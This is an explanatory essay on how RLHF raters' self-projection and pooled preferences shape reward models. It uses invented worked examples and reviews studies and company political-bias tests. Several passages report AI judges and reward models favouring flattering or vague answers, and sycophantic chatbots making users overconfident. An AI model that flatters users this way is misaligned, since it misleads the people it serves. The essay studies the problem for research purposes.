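When one answer was more agreeable than the other, raters chose it about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Raters often had good reason to choose the more agreeable answer, because the user was right. A stricter test uses only the cases where the user made a moral claim that the grader judged to be wrong. In those cases, the chosen answer in Chatbot Arena was more agreeable than the rejected one 23.4 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters chose the less agreeable answer slightly more often.

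These figures weaken the claim that raters generally teach models to flatter. The figures also measure agreement with the person who wrote the message, who in HH-RLHF is someone the rater was pretending to be. If Maria supports the minimum wage but rates answers to a user who opposes it, the answer that flatters the user contradicts her. The analysis also doesn't include what position raters thought each answer took, so it can't distinguish agreement they perceived correctly from agreement they imagined.

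Even a small preference for agreement could matter, since it can decide between answers that are otherwise equally good. But models can become more agreeable even when raters make no mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

AI models that judge answers may choose flattering ones more often than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy, and paired an ordinary answer to each with a more flattering version. People chose the flattering version about half the time, showing no overall preference, while commercial AI models chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. A company that replaces human raters with such models would avoid human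 projection but might make its chatbot more sycophantic.

### Reading a view into a vague answer

Projection does not necessarily change which of two answers a rater picks. Suppose Maria, whose own position is *u* = +2, compares a clear answer at +1 with a vague one at 0 and picks the one that seems closer to her view. If she gives her own position a weight of 0.2 when judging where each answer stands, she places them at +1.2 and +0.4. She still picks the clear answer, because projecting equally onto both moves them closer to her position without changing their order.

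Her choice can change if she projects more onto the vague answer. Suppose she reads the clear answer correctly but gives her own position a weight of 0.5 when she reads the vague one. Both answers then seem to be at +1, and she has no reason to prefer either. Unequal projection is plausible, because a vague answer leaves more for the reader to fill in. But 0.5 is a large weight, slightly above the largest self-projection that He and colleagues found when people predicted a chatbot's economic choices.

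A hypothetical example shows how this could affect a reward model. A company has 100 raters, 60 who lean left and 40 who lean right. They compare a vague answer with a left-leaning one, and each rater prefers the answer that seems closer to their own side. If 40% of the left-leaning raters think the vague answer agrees with them, those 24 raters see no difference and choose at random, so about 12 pick the vague answer.

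Many reward models learn to score answers so that the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the answers' votes. A positive gap in the table means the reward model scores the vague answer higher.

| What the raters do | Votes for the vague answer | Votes for the left-leaning answer | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody misreads the vague answer | 40 | 60 | −0.41 |
| 40% of left-leaning raters think it agrees with them | 52 | 48 | +0.08 |
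| 40% of right-leaning raters also think it leans left | 44 | 56 | −0.24 |

In the second row, the reward model learns to score vague answers higher, although no rater wanted a vague answer for its own sake. This happens whenever more than a third of the left-leaning raters misread the answer. The third row adds a contrast effect on the right. Sixteen right-leaning raters now see both answers as left-leaning and choose at random, so the vague answer loses eight votes and the result reverses. The size of the distortion therefore depends on both how many people make a mistake and which mistake each side makes.

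The example also assumes that raters want an answer that takes their side. If 20 of the 60 left-leaning raters preferred an answer that took no side, the vague answer would get 60 votes without anyone misreading it. A reward model that favours vague political answers is therefore not evidence of projection.

Reward models seem to favour vagueness in at least one field. For 100 questions, mostly about research on language technology, Bharadwaj and colleagues paired a specific answer with one that made many broad claims. Four reward models chose the vague answer more often than the majority of three people did, and their choices differed from that majority's on more than half of the pairs.

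This differs considerably from the invented example, because research questions of this kind give raters little political or moral opinion to project. The gap between the reward models and people also means that the models had not simply copied human taste. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong. That could produce a preference for vagueness even among raters who never think about whether an answer agrees with them.

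Reward models can also push in the other direction. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which reward models gave the same answer a higher score when it stated higher confidence, and could score a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one. The two findings are compatible, because an answer can be both vague and confident ("experts agree that balance matters"). But they make it hard to predict whether training would favour an answer that openly admits uncertainty about the minimum wage.

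### Answering for "most users"

A company can ask raters what they prefer themselves or what most users would prefer. The instructions for the Community Alignment dataset, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), told raters to rely only on their own opinion. Raters who are asked about most users have to guess what a population prefers, and guesses about a population first revealed the false consensus effect.

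In a study by He and colleagues, people's predictions of other participants' economic choices were positively correlated with their own choices in all nine tasks. When raters guess which answer most users want, their guesses probably also correlate with their own preferences, but this is an inference from choices about money.

Dawes's argument shows when it would do harm for raters to give their own opinions when asked what other people want. If raters were a random sample of users, a company could still add up their answers and get a good estimate of what users want. The estimate could be wrong if raters differ from users. Suppose that 60% of raters but only 45% of users prefer a certain answer. If all raters report their own preference, the company will wrongly conclude that most users want that answer. Asking raters for their own opinions would have produced the same 60%, but the company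 would at least know that the figure described raters.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up a preference on the spot and understand the same question differently, especially when it concerns values. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Raters who have never considered what other users want may be especially likely to rely on their own reactions, though the study did not test this.

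### What pooling hides

Developers usually pool all raters' choices before they train a reward model. Suppose 60 of 100 raters find an answer slightly better than the alternative and the other 40 find it insulting. The answer gets 60 votes. It would also get about 60 votes if all 100 raters thought it was a close call and each had a 60% chance of picking it. The reward model learns the same gap in score in both cases, although the raters are divided only in the first.

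Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analysed this problem in *Distributional Preference Learning*, using the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the data, such as their values. They showed that when such context exists, a standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores an answer by how often it beats the alternatives and ignores how strongly anyone feels. Pooling raters' choices would also hide misreadings. In the invented example, the company would see 52 votes for the vague answer, but not that 12 came from people who thought it took their side.

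Newer research has tested whether raters' politics affect the finished model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate the answers that a model without safety filters gave to prompts about gender. Conservatives rated the answers as 27.9% more sensitive and 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. The two groups' ratings of toxicity, helpfulness and stereotyping did not differ significantly.

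The researchers then trained seven models on liberals' and, separately, conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness. Another AI model scored emotional awareness about 5 percentage points higher, on average, after training on liberals' ratings, perhaps because liberals had judged the original answers more harshly. This shows that a political difference between raters can affect the models trained on their ratings, but not that either group misread anything, since people can judge the same answer by different standards. Raters also disagreed a great deal with others on their own political side.

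The method of combining ratings also mattered. When Ali and colleagues trained models to be less toxic, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for a majority vote and 0.039 for using only the cases where all raters agreed. Requiring full agreement discards most of the data, which may partly explain the small reduction. But averaging the ratings for each answer reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all, so the amount of data is probably not the whole explanation.

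Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven reward models score the possible answers to questions from Pew Research surveys, then compared the scores with the opinions of 60 groups of Americans. The seven models mostly matched the same groups best. Their scores were closest to the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education, and further from those of some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. If other reward models also match people with more extreme views less well, training with them may pull answers away from both political extremes. Elle's comparison does not show that this pattern comes from raters, and it could also come from the language models that developers turned into reward models.

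In everyday use, raters' politics seem to matter less than their age. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK talk to two unnamed models at once about a topic of their choice and pick the better one. Across 28 models, rank within a political group differed from overall rank by an average of 1.5 places, compared with 2.8 for age groups. Most people probably did not choose to talk about politics, so the average could hide larger differences on questions like the minimum wage. When asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, participants called it a tie 65% of the time. In those cases, raters may have seen little difference in values to reward.

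### Checking less

Raters may check an answer less carefully if they think it agrees with them. There is better evidence that people look harder for flaws when they expect opposition. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, people who had read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party argued with it more. Nobody in the experiment read that ChatGPT favored their party, so it only indirectly supports the idea that people check less when they expect agreement.

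*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse movements to track how raters read pairs of answers. Raters were more likely to re-read the answer they chose than the one they rejected, perhaps to confirm that it was good. This habit could lead them to miss what was right about the other answer, though it might also help them catch errors in the one they preferred. The study did not record whether raters thought either answer shared their values.

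Petrova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which people were less sensitive to errors and favored answers that matched their stance, while advanced language models put more weight on correctness. This is consistent with the idea that agreement makes people careless, but people could like agreement and be poor at spotting errors without one causing the other. A direct test would need to put the same error into answers that take different sides.

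Conversations with sycophantic chatbots seem to make people surer of themselves. In an experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a more sycophantic chatbot raised participants' certainty by 0.17 to 0.20 standard deviations. Their accuracy fell in one of two statistical analyses and did not change reliably in the other. People who are more certain have less reason to check, though these participants were making their own decisions, not rating answers for a company.

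Suppose, again with invented numbers, that raters notice a factual error in 70% of the answers they think oppose them and 40% of those they think agree with them. They then miss the error 30% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second. If Maria and Paul both think that a vague answer is on their side, each is twice as likely to miss an error in it as they would be if they thought it opposed them. A vague answer may also contain fewer claims that anyone could check.

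Raters can also be careless because they are tired or overworked. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests, as a possibility to test, that when many raters work under the same conditions, their errors may point in the same direction and pass into the reward model. The same reasoning applies to projection. If raters' political views are evenly spread, some of their errors will cancel out, but if most raters share a view, adding more raters like them will not correct the errors.

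### Reading an answer instead of predicting one

All four routes have the same weakness. The people who projected their own choices onto GPT-4o had seen none of its answers, whereas raters read the answers they judge. Reading them could greatly reduce the error, or even reverse it, so that raters overestimate how much the model differs from them (a contrast effect).

Reading a chatbot's answers doesn't always correct people, however. Many participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment missed a chatbot's disagreement, and nearly half of those in Fisher and colleagues' experiment missed a partisan model's bias. Professional raters might do better, because they see many answers and often compare two side by side. PsyPost's *a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* notes that participants in Fisher and colleagues' experiment who knew more about AI were slightly less influenced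 by the model's bias.

A rater also usually sees only one version of a conversation. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a user who is likely to get an affirming answer whether they ask if films are getting longer or if films are getting shorter. A rater who saw both conversations would realise that the chatbot had no view of its own, but if she saw only one, she could understand it correctly and still be wrong about what the chatbot tells other people.

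Even a modest improvement in how accurately raters read answers could change what a reward model learns. In the invented example, the vague answer gets 46 votes and loses if 20% of the left-leaning raters misread it instead of 40%, and the right-leaning raters read it correctly.

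## Measuring the error and keeping it out of evaluations

Nobody knows how many real raters misread answers in this way. To find out, researchers need three measurements on the same question: the user's own position (*u*), the position the user attributes to the chatbot (*p*) and the position the chatbot's answers show (*m*). Most of the main studies omit at least one of these or measure it only roughly.

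| Study | *u* | *p* | *m* | What the results can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Own choice | Paid prediction | GPT-4o's average choice | How much people project, for economic choices |
| Ellis and Huang | Own choices between lotteries | How often each agent would match them | Each agent's choices | Whether people know which agent suits them |
| Westwood and colleagues | Party | Slant, judged against the reader's idea of fairness | Not measured separately | Whether the parties disagree about slant |
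| Kim and colleagues | Written opinion | Whether the chatbot mostly agreed | Assigned stance | How often people miss disagreement |
| Fisher and colleagues | Party | Whether the model was biased, without a direction | Assigned side | How often people notice a bias |
| He, Horne and Nevo | Place on a political scale | Chatbot's place on the same scale | Assigned side, with no score on that scale | Whether people recognise a chatbot's side |
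| Eder and colleagues | Opinion beforehand | Not measured | Assigned side | Whether people reward agreement |
| CITP | Party and ideology | Not measured | Answers with memory on and off | How far personalisation moves answers |

Only He and colleagues recorded all three on one scale, and they asked no political questions.

### A test for political questions

Their design would need only a few changes. Take the question of whether a state should raise its minimum wage, with positions from 1 (firmly against) to 7 (firmly for). A sound test would have four steps:

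1. Participants give their own position, ideally a few days early so that they don't just repeat the number later.
2. They predict, for money, what the chatbot will answer in their own account and what it will answer in a new one.
3. The researchers put the question to the chatbot several times in both accounts.
4. They subtract the chatbot's average answer from each prediction and check whether the error rises with the participant's own position.

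He and colleagues paid for predictions within 10% of GPT-4o's average, so the range that earned the bonus was narrower when the average was small. It ran from about 10.6 to 12.9 tokens in the smaller bet, and from about 157 to 192 for the delayed payment. Participants who were unsure therefore had a slight reason to guess high. A fixed margin, such as half a point on the seven-point scale, would remove that reason.

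The new account should be in the same app that participants use. CITP points out that most audits query models through an API, a connection for software developers, and that the commercial products behave differently. Participants should also see the exact question that researchers put to the chatbot. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn et al., 2025) collected 88,110 responses from 11 models and found that measures of political bias were often unstable when the prompt's wording changed. If participants imagine one wording and the researchers use another, some of the measured error will come from that difference.

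Chatbots usually answer in paragraphs, so someone has to turn each answer into a number. Researchers could have a panel drawn equally from both parties rate the answers on the scale, and ask participants to predict the panel's average rating.

Suppose that users at 1, 3, 5 and 7 make the following predictions, and that they expect the same answer in both accounts:

| User's position | Prediction | Answer in own account | Error | Answer in new account | Error |
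|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | −0.1 | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.9 | +0.5 | 2.9 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 3.1 | +1.1 | 2.9 | +1.3 |
| 7 | 5.0 | 3.3 | +1.7 | 2.9 | +2.1 |

Users' predictions rise by 0.4 points for each one-point increase in their own position. The chatbot's answers in their accounts also rise, by 0.1 points, because it has adapted slightly to each user. The error therefore has a slope of 0.3. Comparing the predictions only with answers from a new account would give a slope of 0.4.

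The user at 1 is almost exactly right about her own account, but she projects as much as the other three. All four users also expect answers that are too favourable to a rise, by 0.8 points on average, and in her case the two errors nearly cancel out.

If users answered carelessly about their own positions, the estimated slope would be too flat. For example, if a fifth of the variation in the recorded positions were noise, a true slope of 0.375 would be estimated as 0.3. Asking several questions on the same issue would allow a correction like the one He and colleagues made. Random variation in the chatbot's answers is less of a problem because it makes the estimate less precise but doesn't flatten the slope.

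Such a test would not be expensive. He and colleagues paid their 300 participants an average of $4.15 each for about 13 minutes, or roughly $1,250 in total. Their standard errors were no larger than 0.07, and with that precision a slope of 0.3 would be clearly distinguishable from zero.

### Whether the error survives reading

A wrong first guess matters less if people drop it after reading a few answers. Krueger and Clement tested this for guesses about other students by showing participants what others had chosen. In a chatbot study, participants could read eight randomly chosen answers from the new account and then predict the average again.

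How far the slope should fall depends on how much weight the first guess deserves. Suppose it deserves as much as two sample answers, a number chosen only for illustration. After eight answers, it should make up 2/(2 + 8), or a fifth, of the new prediction. If the eight answers average 2.9, the users at 1 and 7 should move from 2.6 and 5.0 to about 2.8 and 3.3, and the slope should fall from 0.4 to 0.08. If it were still 0.3, users would be showing what Krueger and Clement call a "truly false" consensus effect, because they would be relying too much on their own opinions despite having better evidence.

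Participants should also place each sample answer on the scale. If users at 1 and 7 place the same answer differently, they are misreading it. If they place it the same way but still make different predictions, they have read it correctly but given it too little weight. Misreading is the bigger worry for human feedback, because raters judge answers they can see. The placements would also show any contrast effect.

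### Why surveys of perceived alignment make weak scores

A company could instead ask users how well its chatbot matches their values. The replies would help predict whether users will trust the chatbot or let it act for them, but they are a weak measure of how well it actually matches their values.

In He and colleagues' model, users who anticipate only 15% of a chatbot's bias (*r* = 0.15) perceive a bias of 10 as 1.5. If the developer cuts the bias to 2, users perceive 0.3, so an 8-point improvement looks like 1.2 points to them. With equally noisy responses, a survey would need about 44 times as many people as a direct measurement to detect the change, because the required number grows with the square of 8/1.2.

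Self-projection hides even more of the improvement. Suppose users' tastes have a standard deviation of 5 around the average and ρ is 0.4, so that users perceive only 60% of what makes them unusual:

| | Bias of 10 | Bias of 2 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average squared gap between user and chatbot | 5² + 10² = 125 | 5² + 2² = 29 | 77% |
| Gap that users perceive | 3² + 1.5² = 11.25 | 3² + 0.3² = 9.09 | 19% |

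These values of *r* and ρ come from people who had not seen any of the model's answers. People who use a chatbot every day may anticipate more of its bias, although experienced users in the experiment did not predict more accurately. If *r* were 0.8, the same improvement would register as 6.4 points and the survey would be a reasonable guide.

### The companies' own tests

AI companies mostly measure political bias without asking the public. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. OpenAI's GPT-5 thinking model scores the answers from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and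 refusing to answer without good reason. Older models scored as high as 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero.

This score cannot serve as *m* because it doesn't show which party, if either, a model favours. Readers in Westwood and colleagues' study thought o3 favoured the Democrats, but a model that favoured Republicans, or one that flattered everybody, could just as easily score 0.138.

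OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses had nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be higher. If 1% of all responses were political, for example, up to 1% of those could be biased under this estimate. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that the public probably perceives more bias than the tests found.

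In OpenAI's test, emotional liberal questions pulled models furthest from objectivity, which seems to conflict with Törnberg and Schimmel's audit, where a conservative introduction moved answers much more than a progressive one. Both results could be true of a model that leans left by default. For example, the model might start 0.5 points left of neutral, then move to 1.0 left for a liberal and to 0.7 right for a conservative. The liberal would get the more slanted answer even though the conservative caused the larger shift.

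Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) instead tests whether models help both political sides equally well. Models answer 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, such as one for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay defending the Republican alternative, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Some models ran with their usual system prompt (a company's standing instructions) and others ran without one.

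A model can do well on this test and still lean to one side when a user asks a neutral question. In late summer 2025, members of the public rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. A few months later, Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test. Both results are right if Grok writes equally good essays for both parties but recommends left-leaning policies when asked for its own view. Gemini did well on both measures.

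Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against other models. On even-handedness, it agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic rightly takes this as a sign that models are more consistent, but people with different politics may disagree because they have different ideas of fairness, and consistent grading doesn't capture those differences. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the largest gap between the models' grades was for Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response sounded neutral and helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

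Anthropic has kept using the test. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and says that three outside organisations are reviewing how Claude handles political conversations and free expression. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from more equal treatment of requests for humorous political stories and for persuasion. A Claude model still did the grading, and scores this high leave little room to detect further improvement.

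Hall objects to companies grading themselves. In *AI’s Political Architecture*, he reports that models' grades of political bias "frequently diverge" from the judgements of ordinary Americans, though he gives no figure. He also argues that a model may fail to notice a bias it shares, and that the public won't trust a company's marks for its own product even if they are accurate. He wants companies to publish ratings by users and independent organisations alongside their own results. (Hall is a paid adviser to Meta, on other matters.)

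His evidence shows that models are poor substitutes for people's perceptions, but not that they are poor at placing a text on a scale. Benoit and colleagues (2025) averaged several models' estimates of where political parties stand on six issues and found that the averages correlated highly with country specialists' ratings. Placing a party on a scale doesn't require a view about what is fair. So it might be sensible to use models, with human checks, to estimate *m*, and to have people report *p*.

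Companies could also adjust the models' grades. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical method for relating models' grades to people's and narrowing the gap between them. This helps if the goal is to predict how people will grade answers, but if those people misread the answers, the adjusted grades will include their mistakes.

### Getting better judgements from raters

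Errors from projection partly cancel out when raters have opposing views. For example, a neutral answer might sit at 0 on a scale where left-leaning raters are at +2 and right-leaning raters are at −2. If all raters give their own view a weight of 0.2, left-leaning raters place the answer at +0.4 and right-leaning raters place it at −0.4. The average rating is 0 for a balanced panel, but +0.24 for a panel with four left-leaning raters for every right-leaning one.

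Balancing the panel doesn't help enough if the two sides make different mistakes. If only the left-leaning raters project, the balanced panel averages +0.2, which looks like a slight lean in the answer. Reporting the groups separately would reveal the disagreement (+0.4 and 0), though not which group was right. The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Westwood and colleagues' ratings show that pooling can hide differences between parties, but no published experiment appears to have compared reward models trained on balanced and unbalanced panels to test whether balance reduces the effect of misreading.

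Raters also need separate questions for "I agree with this answer" and "this answer is fair", and it would help to ask them where the answer stands. Suppose Maria, whose own position is +2, places an answer at +1.2 and says it is 0.4 points too favourable to a higher minimum wage, so a fair answer, for her, is at +0.8. Paul, at −2, places the same answer at +0.4 and calls it 1.2 points too favourable, so his fair answer is at −0.8. Their own positions are 4 points apart, their placements 0.8 and their fair answers 1.6. Dividing the second and third gaps by the first gives a ρ of 0.2 and a λ (the pull of a reader's own view on what counts as fair) of 0.4. A single question about bias could not separate the two.

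Hall's data come closest to showing that this would work. His respondents rated slant and quality separately, and their preference for unslanted answers suggests that they did not equate a good answer with one that took their side. But nobody asked them whether they agreed with the answers, and agreement may have coloured their ratings of slant. Putting the questions to separate groups of raters with similar views would limit this problem.

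To find out which group is misreading, a company could mix in answers whose lean it already knows. If Paul places neutral answers at −0.4 on average, the company can add 0.4 to his placements of similar answers. It shouldn't apply the same correction to every answer, since he may project more onto vague answers than onto clear ones. OpenAI used its reference answers similarly to check its automated grader, and could do the same with human raters.

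The difficulty is knowing which way an answer leans. Kim and colleagues' chatbot may have softened the disagreement it was supposed to express, so telling a chatbot to take a side is not enough. A safer method is to build each answer from a fixed list of arguments, for example two on each side given equal space, and have readers from both parties check the result. Companies should also be cautious about dropping raters who fail, because removing the least consistent raters changed many of the majority verdicts in Ghafouri and colleagues' study.

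Another approach is to ask raters what other raters will say. Dražen Prelec, a psychologist at MIT, proposed a scoring rule of this kind in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), for questions that have no answer key. Each person gives an opinion and predicts how everyone else's opinions will divide. The opinion earns

ln(actual share who gave that opinion / average predicted share),

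where the average is a geometric mean. If 60% of raters call an answer fair and the average prediction was 50%, "fair" earns ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18, and "unfair" earns ln(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. An opinion does well when it is more common than people expected.

A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. For each opinion, it multiplies the actual share by the logarithm of the ratio of the predicted share to the actual share, then adds up the results. A rater who predicts the 60–40 split exactly gets 0, the maximum, and one who predicts 80–20 gets about −0.10.

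This encourages honesty because of Dawes's argument about the bag of chips. A rater who finds an answer fair has one piece of evidence that others will too, so she should expect "fair" to be more common than the average person predicts. She therefore does best by giving her real opinion. Prelec proved this for large groups of people who start with the same beliefs and update them correctly. Krueger and Clement's students did not update correctly, so his result may not hold for real raters.

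The method has worked outside AI. In a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists by John, Loewenstein and Prelec, those who had the incentive admitted to questionable research practices more often. Researchers have also begun to apply related rules, known as peer prediction, to AI evaluation, for example by scoring a model's answers on how well they help predict other models' answers. But these uses aim to get honest or truthful answers. Rewarding honesty won't correct a rater who sincerely believes that a vague answer takes her side, because she is already being honest.

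The predictions may be more useful than the payments. Suppose that raters who call an answer fair expect 70% of the panel to call it fair, while raters who call it unfair expect 40% to do so. That 30-point gap measures the raters' own false consensus effect. It could be reasonable for new raters, since Dawes's formula allows a gap of up to 33 points when one's own opinion is the only evidence, but it would be far too large for raters who have seen the results of a hundred earlier votes on similar answers.
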